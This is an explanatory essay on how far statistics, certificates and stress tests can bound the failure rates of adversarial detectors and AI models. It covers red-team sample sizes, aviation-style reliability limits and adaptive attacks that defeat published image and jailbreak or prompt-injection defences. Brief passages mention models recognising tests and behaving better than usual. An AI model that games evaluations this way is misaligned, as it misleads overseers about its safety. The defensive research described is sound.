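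Convex losses can still work for particular data. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) explains that for data with a density, the usual convex losses are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect its risk. It is unique in this sense if, under some optimal attack, almost no inputs are equally likely to be normal or fraudulent. The two bell curves centred at 0 and 2 meet this condition as long as r is below 1. At r = 1 the adversary can make the curves identical, and convex losses fail.

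Frank also bounds how quickly the error falls. If the probability of every label is at least 25 percentage points away from 50% under an optimal attack, a network whose hinge loss is within 0.01 of the minimum has an adversarial error within 5.2 percentage points of the minimum. The condition applies to the data after the attack. In one of Frank's examples, the original labels are clear-cut but the best robust classifier is still not unique, so a developer cannot rely on inspecting clean data to check the condition.

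All these results assume the developer can compute the worst change to each training example. In practice, developers run an attack algorithm to search for it, and a weak attack makes the training loss look lower than it is.

### Using an adversary to find a misspecified model

The approximation error is hard to measure because the best function is unknown. In *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) found a way to detect when this error matters. Their adversary can change how often different kinds of input occur, but cannot alter the inputs themselves.

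Suppose a bank gets 90% of its payments from branch customers and 10% from online customers, and its family of detectors contains just two rules:

| | Branch errors | Online errors | Overall, 10% online | Overall, 50% online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% |
| Rule 2 | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |

Ordinary training picks rule 1. If the adversary can raise the online share to as much as 50%, robust training picks rule 2, whose worst-case error is 8%, compared with 16% for rule 1. The choices differ because no rule in the family is best for both groups. If the family also contained a rule with errors of 2% and 10%, both kinds of training would choose it, and the bank would not need to worry about changes in the mix of customers.

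Wen and colleagues turn this into a general test. The adversary assigns each example a weight. The weights must average 1 and vary smoothly between similar examples. The developer trains one model normally and another against this adversary, then compares their worst-case losses on held-out data. If the losses differ, no model in the family is best for every weighting. In principle, the losses can also match when no such model exists, but Wen and colleagues describe these cases as contrived and found none in their experiments.

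In a simulation with 500 points, straight lines were fitted to data from a straight line and from a cubic curve. The two losses were very close for the straight-line data, whatever the adversary's power. For the cubic data, they differed clearly even with a moderately powerful adversary.

They then tested linear models on ten real datasets, including survival times for 1,523 cancer patients. The gap was statistically significant for only two, one on liver disorders and one on cars' fuel consumption, and neither gap remained significant when they switched to a more flexible family of models. Standard methods of reweighting the training data to match the test data reduced the loss on those two datasets, but brought no significant improvement on the others and sometimes made predictions worse.

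The result depends on how much power the developer gives the adversary. Wen and colleagues note that a very weak adversary finds no problem in any dataset and a very strong one finds problems in all of them. The test assumes that the probability of each label for a given input never changes, so the bank can use it to check the effect of a growing share of online customers, but not of a new kind of fraud that looks like a normal payment.

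### A certificate for a single input

Some guarantees avoid the gap between the ideal and the trained classifier because the developer computes them for the trained classifier itself. A well-known example is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It works with any base classifier, however it was trained.

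The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each, and returns the most common label. The noise is independent for each measurement and has standard deviation σ. Suppose the base classifier labels a noisy copy "attack" with probability p. How much can an adversary reduce p by moving the input a distance R?

The noisy copies of the original and altered inputs follow two Gaussian distributions with centres R apart. The likelihood ratio between them depends only on the position along the line that joins the centres. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the base classifier whose probability falls the most is one that answers "attack" on one side of a plane perpendicular to that line. For that classifier, the probability falls from p to

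Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For every other base classifier, the probability stays at least this high. The answer "attack" therefore keeps its majority as long as

R < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The developer doesn't know p and must estimate a lower limit for it from the noisy copies. Suppose the base classifier gives the same answer on all 100,000 copies, and the developer accepts a 0.001 probability that the limit is wrong. If p were below 0.99993, the chance of 100,000 identical answers would be less than 0.001, so the developer can use 0.99993 as the limit. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.9.

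This is the largest radius the developer can certify with these settings. If only 99,000 copies agree, the radius is about 1.1, and if 80,000 agree, it is about 0.4. Even if the developer uses a million copies and they all agree, the radius is only about 2.2. More noise would increase the radius for the same level of agreement, but it also makes inputs harder to recognise, so the copies agree less often. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reported a classifier with 49% certified accuracy against changes smaller than 0.5.

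Each certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer for one input will not change within the radius, but not that the answer is correct. If the detector wrongly passes a forged photograph, the certificate guarantees only that it will also pass slightly altered versions. The 0.001 allowance applies separately to each input, so about ten of every 10,000 certificates could be wrong.

Testing on random inputs can show how often certificates are available and correct, but an adversary can start from an input the detector already gets wrong.

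The radius of 1.9 is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the measurements. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each scaled here to run from 0 to 1. An adversary could change three of them from 0 to 1 and stay within the radius. But brightening the whole picture by 0.005 gives a distance of 1.94, just outside it. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel is typically a much larger change. If neighbouring values differ by about 0.05, the distance is about 19, ten times the radius.

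These changes may not fool the detector, but the certificate gives no reason to think that they won't.

### Changes of an unfamiliar kind

A guarantee against one set of changes covers another set only if the first set contains the second. For example, some researchers let the adversary change every number in a picture by up to a fixed amount. The certificate above covers this adversary for amounts up to about 0.0049, or 1.25 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. Many experiments on ImageNet allow four steps, which can produce a Euclidean distance of about 6. Beyond the certificate's range, only experiments can show whether the classifier is also robust to these changes.

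In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Daniel Kang, Yi Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 of ImageNet's classes to resist particular attacks, then tested them with 32 attacks of five types. Training a classifier to resist one type of change did not always help it resist another, and sometimes made it worse at doing so. The results also depended on the size of the changes, so testing at a single size could be misleading.

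The same group then built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark whose attacks include artificial fog and snow, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). To score a classifier on an attack absent from its training, they divided its accuracy under that attack by the accuracy of classifiers trained to resist it. This separates the effect of unfamiliarity from the difficulty of the attack. They found that existing defences gave little protection against unforeseen attacks.

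In *MultiRobustBench* (2023), Sihui Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended classifiers against nine types of attack, including distortions of shape and colour, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over earlier defences, but every classifier did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. This may be partly because the strongest settings would be difficult even for a classifier trained on them. A developer who reports only average robustness would miss this failure, even though an adversary who can choose among the 180 attacks could pick the most effective one.

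## How much confidence can a finite test give?

A developer who cannot prove a bound for a trained detector can still test it and calculate how high its error rate might be. If the detector catches all 299 attacks drawn at random from those it will face, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. The calculation works for any detector, but it assumes that later attacks resemble the tested ones.

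### No failures in n trials

If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the detector catches all n attacks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, this is 5.004% for 298 attacks and 4.95% for 299. A higher miss rate makes catching them all less likely. A developer who claims a miss rate below 1% only after the detector catches all 299 attacks will therefore make a false claim at most 5% of the time.

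For any n, the upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have probability α:

1 − α^(1/n),

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934. If there are k failures, the bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability α. With one failure, the developer needs 473 trials to show a rate below 1%, and with two failures, 628.

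The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the 95% bound after n clean trials is about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 trials. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% describes the test method, not the probability that this particular detector is good. If a developer builds 20 detectors that each miss 1% of attacks and tests each on 299 attacks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

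In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) list two more assumptions. In their example, a safety system survives 4,602 test demands, which supports a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. This result assumes that whoever judges the tests never overlooks a failure, and that each test case is as likely to come up in testing as in use. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, the bound doubles. The second assumption is usually easier to meet for a detector's false-alarm rate than for its miss rate, because developers have plenty of normal data but rarely a random sample of future attacks.

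### A much looser bound

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, also gives an upper bound. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the true average is, with confidence 1 − α, at most the observed average plus

√(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

After 1,000 clean trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, while the exact bound is 0.3%. Getting below 1% takes about 15,000 clean trials with Hoeffding's inequality and 299 with the exact bound. The inequality is loose here because it allows for as much random variation as in a series of fair coin tosses, even when failures are rare. Its margin shrinks like 1/√n, so a bound ten times lower takes 100 times as many clean trials, while the exact bound needs about ten times as many.

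Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, base a proposed safety certificate for AI systems on Hoeffding's inequality. A regulator would set the highest acceptable failure probability, and the developer would have to show by sampling that the system stays below it. Levy and Perl suggest using the inequality to calculate in advance how many samples would certify a failure probability of at most one in a billion with 99% confidence, but they do not give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The exact bound would need 4.6 billion trials without a failure, 500 million times fewer. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

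Hoeffding's inequality also covers results other than pass or fail, which is one reason to use it. Levy and Perl, for instance, average scores between 0 and 1. Each score estimates how likely a random disturbance, such as glare, is to make a neural network misread a given image. But a developer can convert these scores to pass-or-fail results, for example by counting a score of 0.2 as a failure with probability 0.2, and then use the exact bound. A sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, based on relative entropy, also gives the exact bound when there are no failures.

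A better inequality would still not justify a claim of one in a billion, because the scores are estimates, made by fitting a bell curve to the network's confidence in wrong answers. In one check on a language model, where the true value was known, the estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points, or 1.7 million times the proposed limit. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate, so it would not cover a detector's adversary.

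### How far a clean result should change a belief

A confidence bound does not tell a regulator how much to change its mind after a clean test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests in which evaluators send harmful requests to an AI model and count the harmful answers. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under elevated risk, the model gives harmful answers at a rate p, and under acceptable risk, at a lower rate rp. In most of Kaur's examples r is ½. The likelihood ratio for a clean run of n requests is

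[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ,

and multiplying the odds of elevated risk by this number gives the new odds.

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 requests. If the failure rate is 1% under the elevated-risk hypothesis and 0.5% under the alternative, a run with no failures divides the odds of elevated risk by 13.7. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result divides the odds by only 1.3, because a run with no failures is then likely under either hypothesis.

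Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which any single result could move the odds within a given testing budget. There is one ceiling for reassuring results and another for alarming ones. For a fixed set of requests, a clean run is the most reassuring result, so its likelihood ratio sets the ceiling for reassurance. Relabelling or combining the recorded results cannot raise this ceiling, but a stricter judge of the model's answers can, because it counts borderline answers as harmful and so raises the rates being compared.

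To divide the odds by a factor F with at most N requests, the rate p must be above about

ln F / (N(1 − r)).

For a factor of two and 100,000 requests, with r = ½, this boundary is 1.4 in 100,000. If the elevated rate is lower, 100,000 harmless answers can't halve the odds. The boundary depends only mildly on what counts as acceptable, and would be 0.7 in 100,000 if acceptable risk meant no harmful answers.

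Kaur gives the number of harmless answers needed for different factors:

| Odds of elevated risk divided by | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The factor a regulator needs depends on its initial beliefs and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. A regulator that starts with even odds then needs a factor of 100, while one that starts with odds of ten to one in favour of acceptable risk needs a factor of ten.

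Kaur compared eight published test sets with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 requests needed to bound a rate at 1%. The largest has 2,100, but bounding a rate at 0.1% to the same standard takes almost 3,000. Kaur concludes that such tests are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur does not specify which kinds of harm are too rare for these tests, because their true rates are mostly unknown.

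### A clean run or a single failure

Kaur also asks when a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. The answers for 520 requests, converted here from bits to factors, are:

| Elevated rate (acceptable rate is half) | Clean run | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 towards acceptable | 6.8 towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 towards acceptable | 1.8 towards acceptable |
| 0.1% | 1.3 towards acceptable | 1.5 towards elevated |
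| 0.01% | 1.03 towards acceptable | 1.95 towards elevated |

The two results are equally strong at a rate of about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), or 0.13% for 520 requests. The clean run is stronger above this rate, and the single failure is stronger below it. With 100,000 requests, this rate falls to about 0.7 in 100,000.

The table supports Kaur's claim that clean results can outweigh a failure in this case, but only at rates between 0.13% and about 0.27%. Above that range, a single harmful answer also favours acceptable risk, so it doesn't count against the model. At a rate of 1%, for example, the evaluator expects 5.2 harmful answers under elevated risk and 2.6 under acceptable risk, and a single harmful answer is fewer than either hypothesis predicts.

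A failure can also be evidence that the model can produce a certain harmful output at all. If evaluators reproduce the output using a procedure with a 1% false positive rate, the odds that the model can produce it rise by a factor of 100. A run with no failures hardly changes those odds, because a model that can produce the output may do so only rarely. Whether the model can produce the output at all matters more to a detector's owner if an adversary can reuse a successful attack.

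### Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

The same mathematics applies to a skilled tester who adapts each request to the model's previous answers. Let q₁ be the probability that the tester gets a harmful answer from an unsafe model, and q₀ the same probability for an acceptable model. If the tester gets no harmful answer, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

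Suppose q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%. A single failed attempt then divides the odds by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed requests at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If q₀ is 85% instead, five failed attempts divide the odds by only 7.6. If both are 90%, failure provides no evidence, because the tester succeeds equally often against both kinds of model. Kaur objects to reports that give only a tester's success rate, because the value of a test depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe systems.

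To estimate q₁, evaluators need a model they know is unsafe. If the tester succeeds in nine out of ten attempts on such a model, q₁ could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence by the exact method. With q₀ at 10%, a failed attempt on the new model might then divide the odds by only 2.3 instead of nine. The estimate could also be too high if the new model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Kaur considers q₀ even harder to estimate, because that requires a model known to be acceptable.

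The confidence a test gives depends on the number of independent trials, which can be smaller than the number of requests. If a tester sends 100 requests, each based on the last answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial. An independent repetition would start again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information. Requests fixed in advance can also be too similar to count as independent trials. If a test set consists of families of ten similar requests, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a standard approximation divides the number of requests by 1.9 to get the effective number of trials. AdvBench's 520 requests would then count as about 274 trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures would rise from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%.

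Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 shows how the unit of counting can be unclear. The company tested 328 requests and judged that four produced a harmful response. By the exact method, the 95% interval for the share of requests that do so is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each request five times, and the report does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Kaur therefore could not calculate the rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users.

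### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers had a similar argument about aircraft software decades earlier. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is not extravagant. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

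In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test such a system. They assume a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, so one copy of the system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

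Tracking how reliability improves as developers fix bugs may not save enough time to make testing practical. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, developers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target reliability. At ten inputs a second, the last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

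The difficulty comes from the number of inputs. A system that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours, so the probability of failure on each input can be no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a system received only one input a day and testers could run ten a second, they could expect a system failing at the permitted rate to fail within 1.3 years of testing. The flight-control systems that Butler and Finelli consider cannot run that slowly.

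Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours must first see a billion hours without failure.

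Prior knowledge can fill the gap, but nearly all the confidence must then come from it. Suppose an observer wants to conclude, after testing a system for 1,000 hours, that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. With one standard kind of prior, the observer must believe before the test that the system has an even chance of running for 999,000 hours, because the test adds only 1,000.

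Testing can support less demanding targets. The software in the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally allowed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted the revised figure based on the design process and analysis of the software, and later testing under realistic conditions supported it with high confidence.

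Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the common belief that their earlier work set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, and faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But as tests get longer, doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results become more important. After a billion trials with no observed failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a billion on the probability of failure, which means little if the judge might overlook every failure of a certain kind.

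### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experts often have some reason to trust a system before testing it, such as a careful design or a mathematical proof, but few can turn that trust into a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements from them. Of all the priors that fit those statements, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. The method is related to the Gamma-minimax principle.

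Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. Bishop and colleagues examine whether a cautious assessor can then treat a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 as certain. Before any testing, the assessor cannot, because the expert's statement allows a 1% chance that the system fails every time. The overall probability of failure on the next demand could therefore be slightly over 1%.

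A few tests help a great deal, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. The worst prior now puts the remaining 1% on a failure rate high enough to matter but low enough that the tests would probably have missed it. After 100 clean trials, the overall failure probability is at most 0.005%, and after 1,000 it is at most 0.0014%. These limits depend heavily on the expert's confidence. If the expert had been only 50% sure, the limit after 1,000 clean trials would be 0.029%, about 20 times higher. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

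Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start instead with the probability P that software has no faults at all. If it does have faults, let s be the probability that it survives a test of a given length. After one clean test, the probability of surviving another of the same length is

(P + (1 − P)s²)/(P + (1 − P)s).

The chance of passing again is high if s is very small, because faulty software would almost certainly have failed the first test, or if s is near 1, because even faulty software would probably pass again. The chance is lowest at a value of s in between. For P = 50%, that value is 0.41, which gives an 83% chance of passing again. For P = 90%, the chance is at least 97%. An observer with no prior knowledge would put the chance of passing again at 50%.

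This approach suits a short program that someone has proved correct. It is less suited to a trained detector, because normal and adversarial data usually overlap somewhat, which makes a zero error rate impossible. With P = 0 and no other prior information, the worst case is a detector certain to fail eventually, so the method gives no useful prediction. An expert who believes that the error rate is probably very small, but not zero, can use the first approach.

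Later researchers have relaxed some of the other assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives bounds for clean test runs that account for an assessor's doubts about whether the tests were independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) finds the worst-case probability of future operation without failure across a collection of inference problems.

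### Evidence that can be checked at any time

The exact bound requires the developer to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks, and its developer plans 299 trials. If exactly one attack gets through, the developer extends the test to 473 trials, which would have been enough to allow one failure. This raises the probability of falsely claiming a miss rate below 1% from 5% to 7.6%. Extending the test again to 628 trials, to allow two failures, raises it to 9.3%. A developer who keeps extending the test indefinitely is certain to pass eventually.

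A running likelihood ratio avoids this problem. To test a failure rate of 0.1% against a failure rate of 1%, the developer starts with 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after each success and by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, after each failure. The developer declares the failure rate to be below 1% if the product reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

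0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. As in the test by Saha and Ramdas, the product's expected value therefore never rises above 1, so the probability of ever making a false claim is at most 5%, however often the developer checks the product. This follows from Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, and the product is a martingale when its expected next value always equals its current one.

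*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that this guarantee holds even when trials are not independent, as long as the system's probability of failure on each trial, given everything that has happened so far, is at least 1%.

Reaching 20 takes about 331 clean trials. One failure adds about 254, the number of successes needed to make up for a factor of 0.1. The developer can choose a different rate to test against 1%, but has to do so before the test:

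| Rate tested against 1% | Clean trials to reach 20 | Extra trials per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | Cannot recover |
| 0.1% | About 331 | About 254 |
| 0.5% | About 595 | About 138 |

Testing a rate of zero requires the same number of trials as the exact bound, but the first failure reduces the product to zero permanently. Testing 0.5% makes each failure reduce the product less, but nearly doubles the length of a test with no failures. The choice of rate never affects the 5% guarantee, but a poor choice can cause a good detector to fail the test. In the test of 0.1% against 1%, a detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% needs about 445 trials on average. For a detector with a rate of 0.5%, which is also below 1%, the product reaches 20 only about half the time, however long the test runs.

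### When later inputs differ from the tested ones

All these figures, including the 299 trials, Kaur's boundary and the factor of 20, describe failure rates on inputs like those in the test. To apply them to later inputs that may differ, the developer needs to know how much the inputs can change. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the total variation distance between tested and later inputs is at most 5%, the bound on the later failure rate is 5.3%, the original bound plus the distance. If instead no input becomes more than ten times as common as it was in testing, the bound is 3%, ten times the original.

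An adversary does not have to respect either limit. A detector that misses only one attack in 10,000 will probably pass a test of 1,000 random attacks, but its miss rate rises to 100% if an adversary sends only the attacks it misses. Kaur makes the same point about AI models, whose failures may all involve inputs that are rare in the test but common in use.

Kaur compared the wording of requests in AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests from users of chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, requests within the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18, while test requests and real ones averaged 0.057. This shows that the test sets do not represent ordinary use. They could still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

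Even with a perfectly representative sample, no finite test can rule out an adversary that behaves exactly like a normal system until testing ends, as Singh explains.

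## What does stress testing add to a bound?

Random tests rarely include the unusual attacks that an adversary would look for, so a stress test searches for them deliberately. Finding one can refute a guarantee, but failing to find one may be only weak evidence that the guarantee holds.

Suppose a developer claims that no change below a certain size can get a forged photograph past a detector. One successful change refutes this claim, once others have reproduced it and checked that it is small enough. The same change would not refute a claim that the detector misses fewer than 1% of randomly chosen forgeries.

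A search for inputs that evade a detector can fail because the detector is strong or because the search is poor. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested a detector that runs an image classifier many times with random variations and flags images on which the answers disagree. In their first search for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector, the detector caught 60% of the attempts. The search failed for a numerical reason, because it could not find a workable balance between fooling the detector and keeping the change to the image small. They then defeated the detector with another method, which showed that the first result had made it look much stronger than it was.

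As with Kaur's skilled testers, a failed search counts for little unless the same search succeeds on a detector known to be weak.

### Published defences under attack

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting images that an adversary has slightly altered to fool a classifier. They used two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. Several detectors did worse as soon as the attack was stronger than the simple ones in common use, even though it made no effort to avoid detection:

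| Detector | Share caught, simple attacks | Share caught, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra category for altered images (digits) | Nearly 100% | 98.5% |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers (photographs) | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms |
| Statistical test on the inner layers | 80%, with no false alarms (large photographs) | 62%, with 37% false alarms (digits) |
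| Disagreement between randomised runs (digits) | 96%, with under 1% false alarms | 75% |

Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors with attacks designed for each one. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. The first detector in the table had caught 98.5% of the stronger attacks, but an attack designed for it succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more than without the detector. Keeping this detector secret hardly helped, because an adversary who practised on an imitation trained on different data still succeeded 98% of the time.

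Carlini and Wagner blame the detectors' failures on weak attacks in the original tests and on researchers often mistaking quirks of a dataset for properties of altered images. One detector worked on digits because the border pixels of genuine images are almost always exactly zero, while those of altered images were slightly brighter. An adversary could evade it by leaving the border unchanged, and the photographs showed no such difference.

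*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven. It attributes their failure to obfuscated gradients. A gradient describes how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output, and most attacks use it to decide which changes to make. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways in which a defence can disrupt this information: operations with no usable gradient, randomness, and very long chains of computation. The classifier still makes errors, but the usual attacks no longer find them, so a developer who tests only with those attacks will overestimate the defence.

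Florian Tramèr and colleagues repeated the exercise in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), they broke all thirteen defences they tested, which had been published between 2018 and 2020. Across the three studies, attacks designed for the specific defence defeated 30 of 32 defences. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) concludes that testers must assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and can adapt to it.

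The pattern has since recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90% for most of the defences. They blame developers for no longer testing against strong attacks that adapt to the defence, although researchers had learned to do so for images years before. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which gives the number of defences Nasr and colleagues tested as twelve, also describes a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight prompt injection defences.

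The original figures may still be accurate despite these results. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives several published defences a harder test than their developers did, and describes the results as "not a correction of the original papers". A defence can stop every attack in its original test and fail against the next one, so it is a mistake to read a near-zero success rate for a few known attacks as a bound on all attacks.

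With a certified defence, no search can find a successful attack within the certified radius if the proof and the program are correct. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that these radii are typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice.

### Leaving out a family of attacks

A developer cannot test a detector on attacks that nobody has invented, but can simulate such a test by holding out known attacks. The developer sorts known attacks into families by how they work, trains the detector on all but one family, and tests it on the one left out. Repeating this for each family shows how well the detector handles kinds of attack that were absent from its training. The benchmarks of unforeseen changes to images apply the same idea to classifiers.

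The results for the disagreement detector in the table come close to such a test. It missed 4% of the digits altered by two simple attacks and 25% of those altered by the stronger one. On the small photographs, it missed only 5% of the images altered by the stronger attack.

To draw a conclusion about future attacks, the developer has to assume that the next family will differ from the known ones about as much as they differ from each other. The number of trials is then the number of families, however many examples each contains. If a detector copes with all five of a developer's families, the exact method from the previous section gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the chance that a sixth would defeat it. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 families, all handled successfully. These figures are a rough guide, because the developer trains a slightly different detector for each trial, on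 overlapping data.

The known families may also be old. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a survey of backdoor defences, finds that the newest of the five attacks most often used to test them dates from 2021.

A detector can also catch unfamiliar attacks and still fail against one designed for it. Carlini and Wagner trained the first detector in the table on attacks that aimed for any wrong answer, then tested it on attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer. It caught these too, and so passed a mild version of the held-out test, but it gave almost no protection against an adversary who took the detector into account.

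### Estimating the rate of rare failures

If failures are very rare, a tester can run more tests where failures are most likely and then correct for the oversampling, a method called importance sampling. Suppose 1% of the situations a system meets are hard, and the system fails in one in 100 of these and one in a million of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000. Drawing half of all tests from the hard situations makes them 50 times as common as they really are, so each failure there counts as 1/50 of a failure. Each failure in an easy situation counts as about two, because those situations are now about half as common. The weighted failures divided by the number of tests give the right failure rate on average, and this method takes about 1/26 as many tests as random sampling for the same accuracy.

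Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, prove that the most accurate estimate comes from choosing each situation in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability. In the example, this gives the half-and-half split. But the tester does not know the failure probabilities, and a good system fails too rarely for the tester to learn them by watching it. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict failures, using data from earlier versions of the system, saved during training, that had failed much more often.

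One of the tested systems controlled a simulated human body that had to stay on its feet. In the median case, the finished system fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a fall, more than the system's whole training used. A tester guided by the predictor needed 33 episodes on average to find a fall in the median case. For a simulated car, the guided search needed 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

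Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding one failure, because the tester has to cover all the ways of failing. The guided method needed 15,000 episodes of the standing task to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

This method assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to how the finished one fails. If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous kind of situation as safe, the tester will seldom try it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using the random test's estimate if that test finds several failures. In the worst case, this takes twice as much testing as random testing alone.

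The method in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) needs no weaker versions, but it needs a score for how close each input comes to causing a failure. It starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the lowest among the 1,000 kept. It then repeats the process, and each round reaches inputs about ten times rarer than the last. Multiplying together the shares kept in each round gives an estimate of the failure rate, so seven rounds are enough to estimate a probability of one in ten million.

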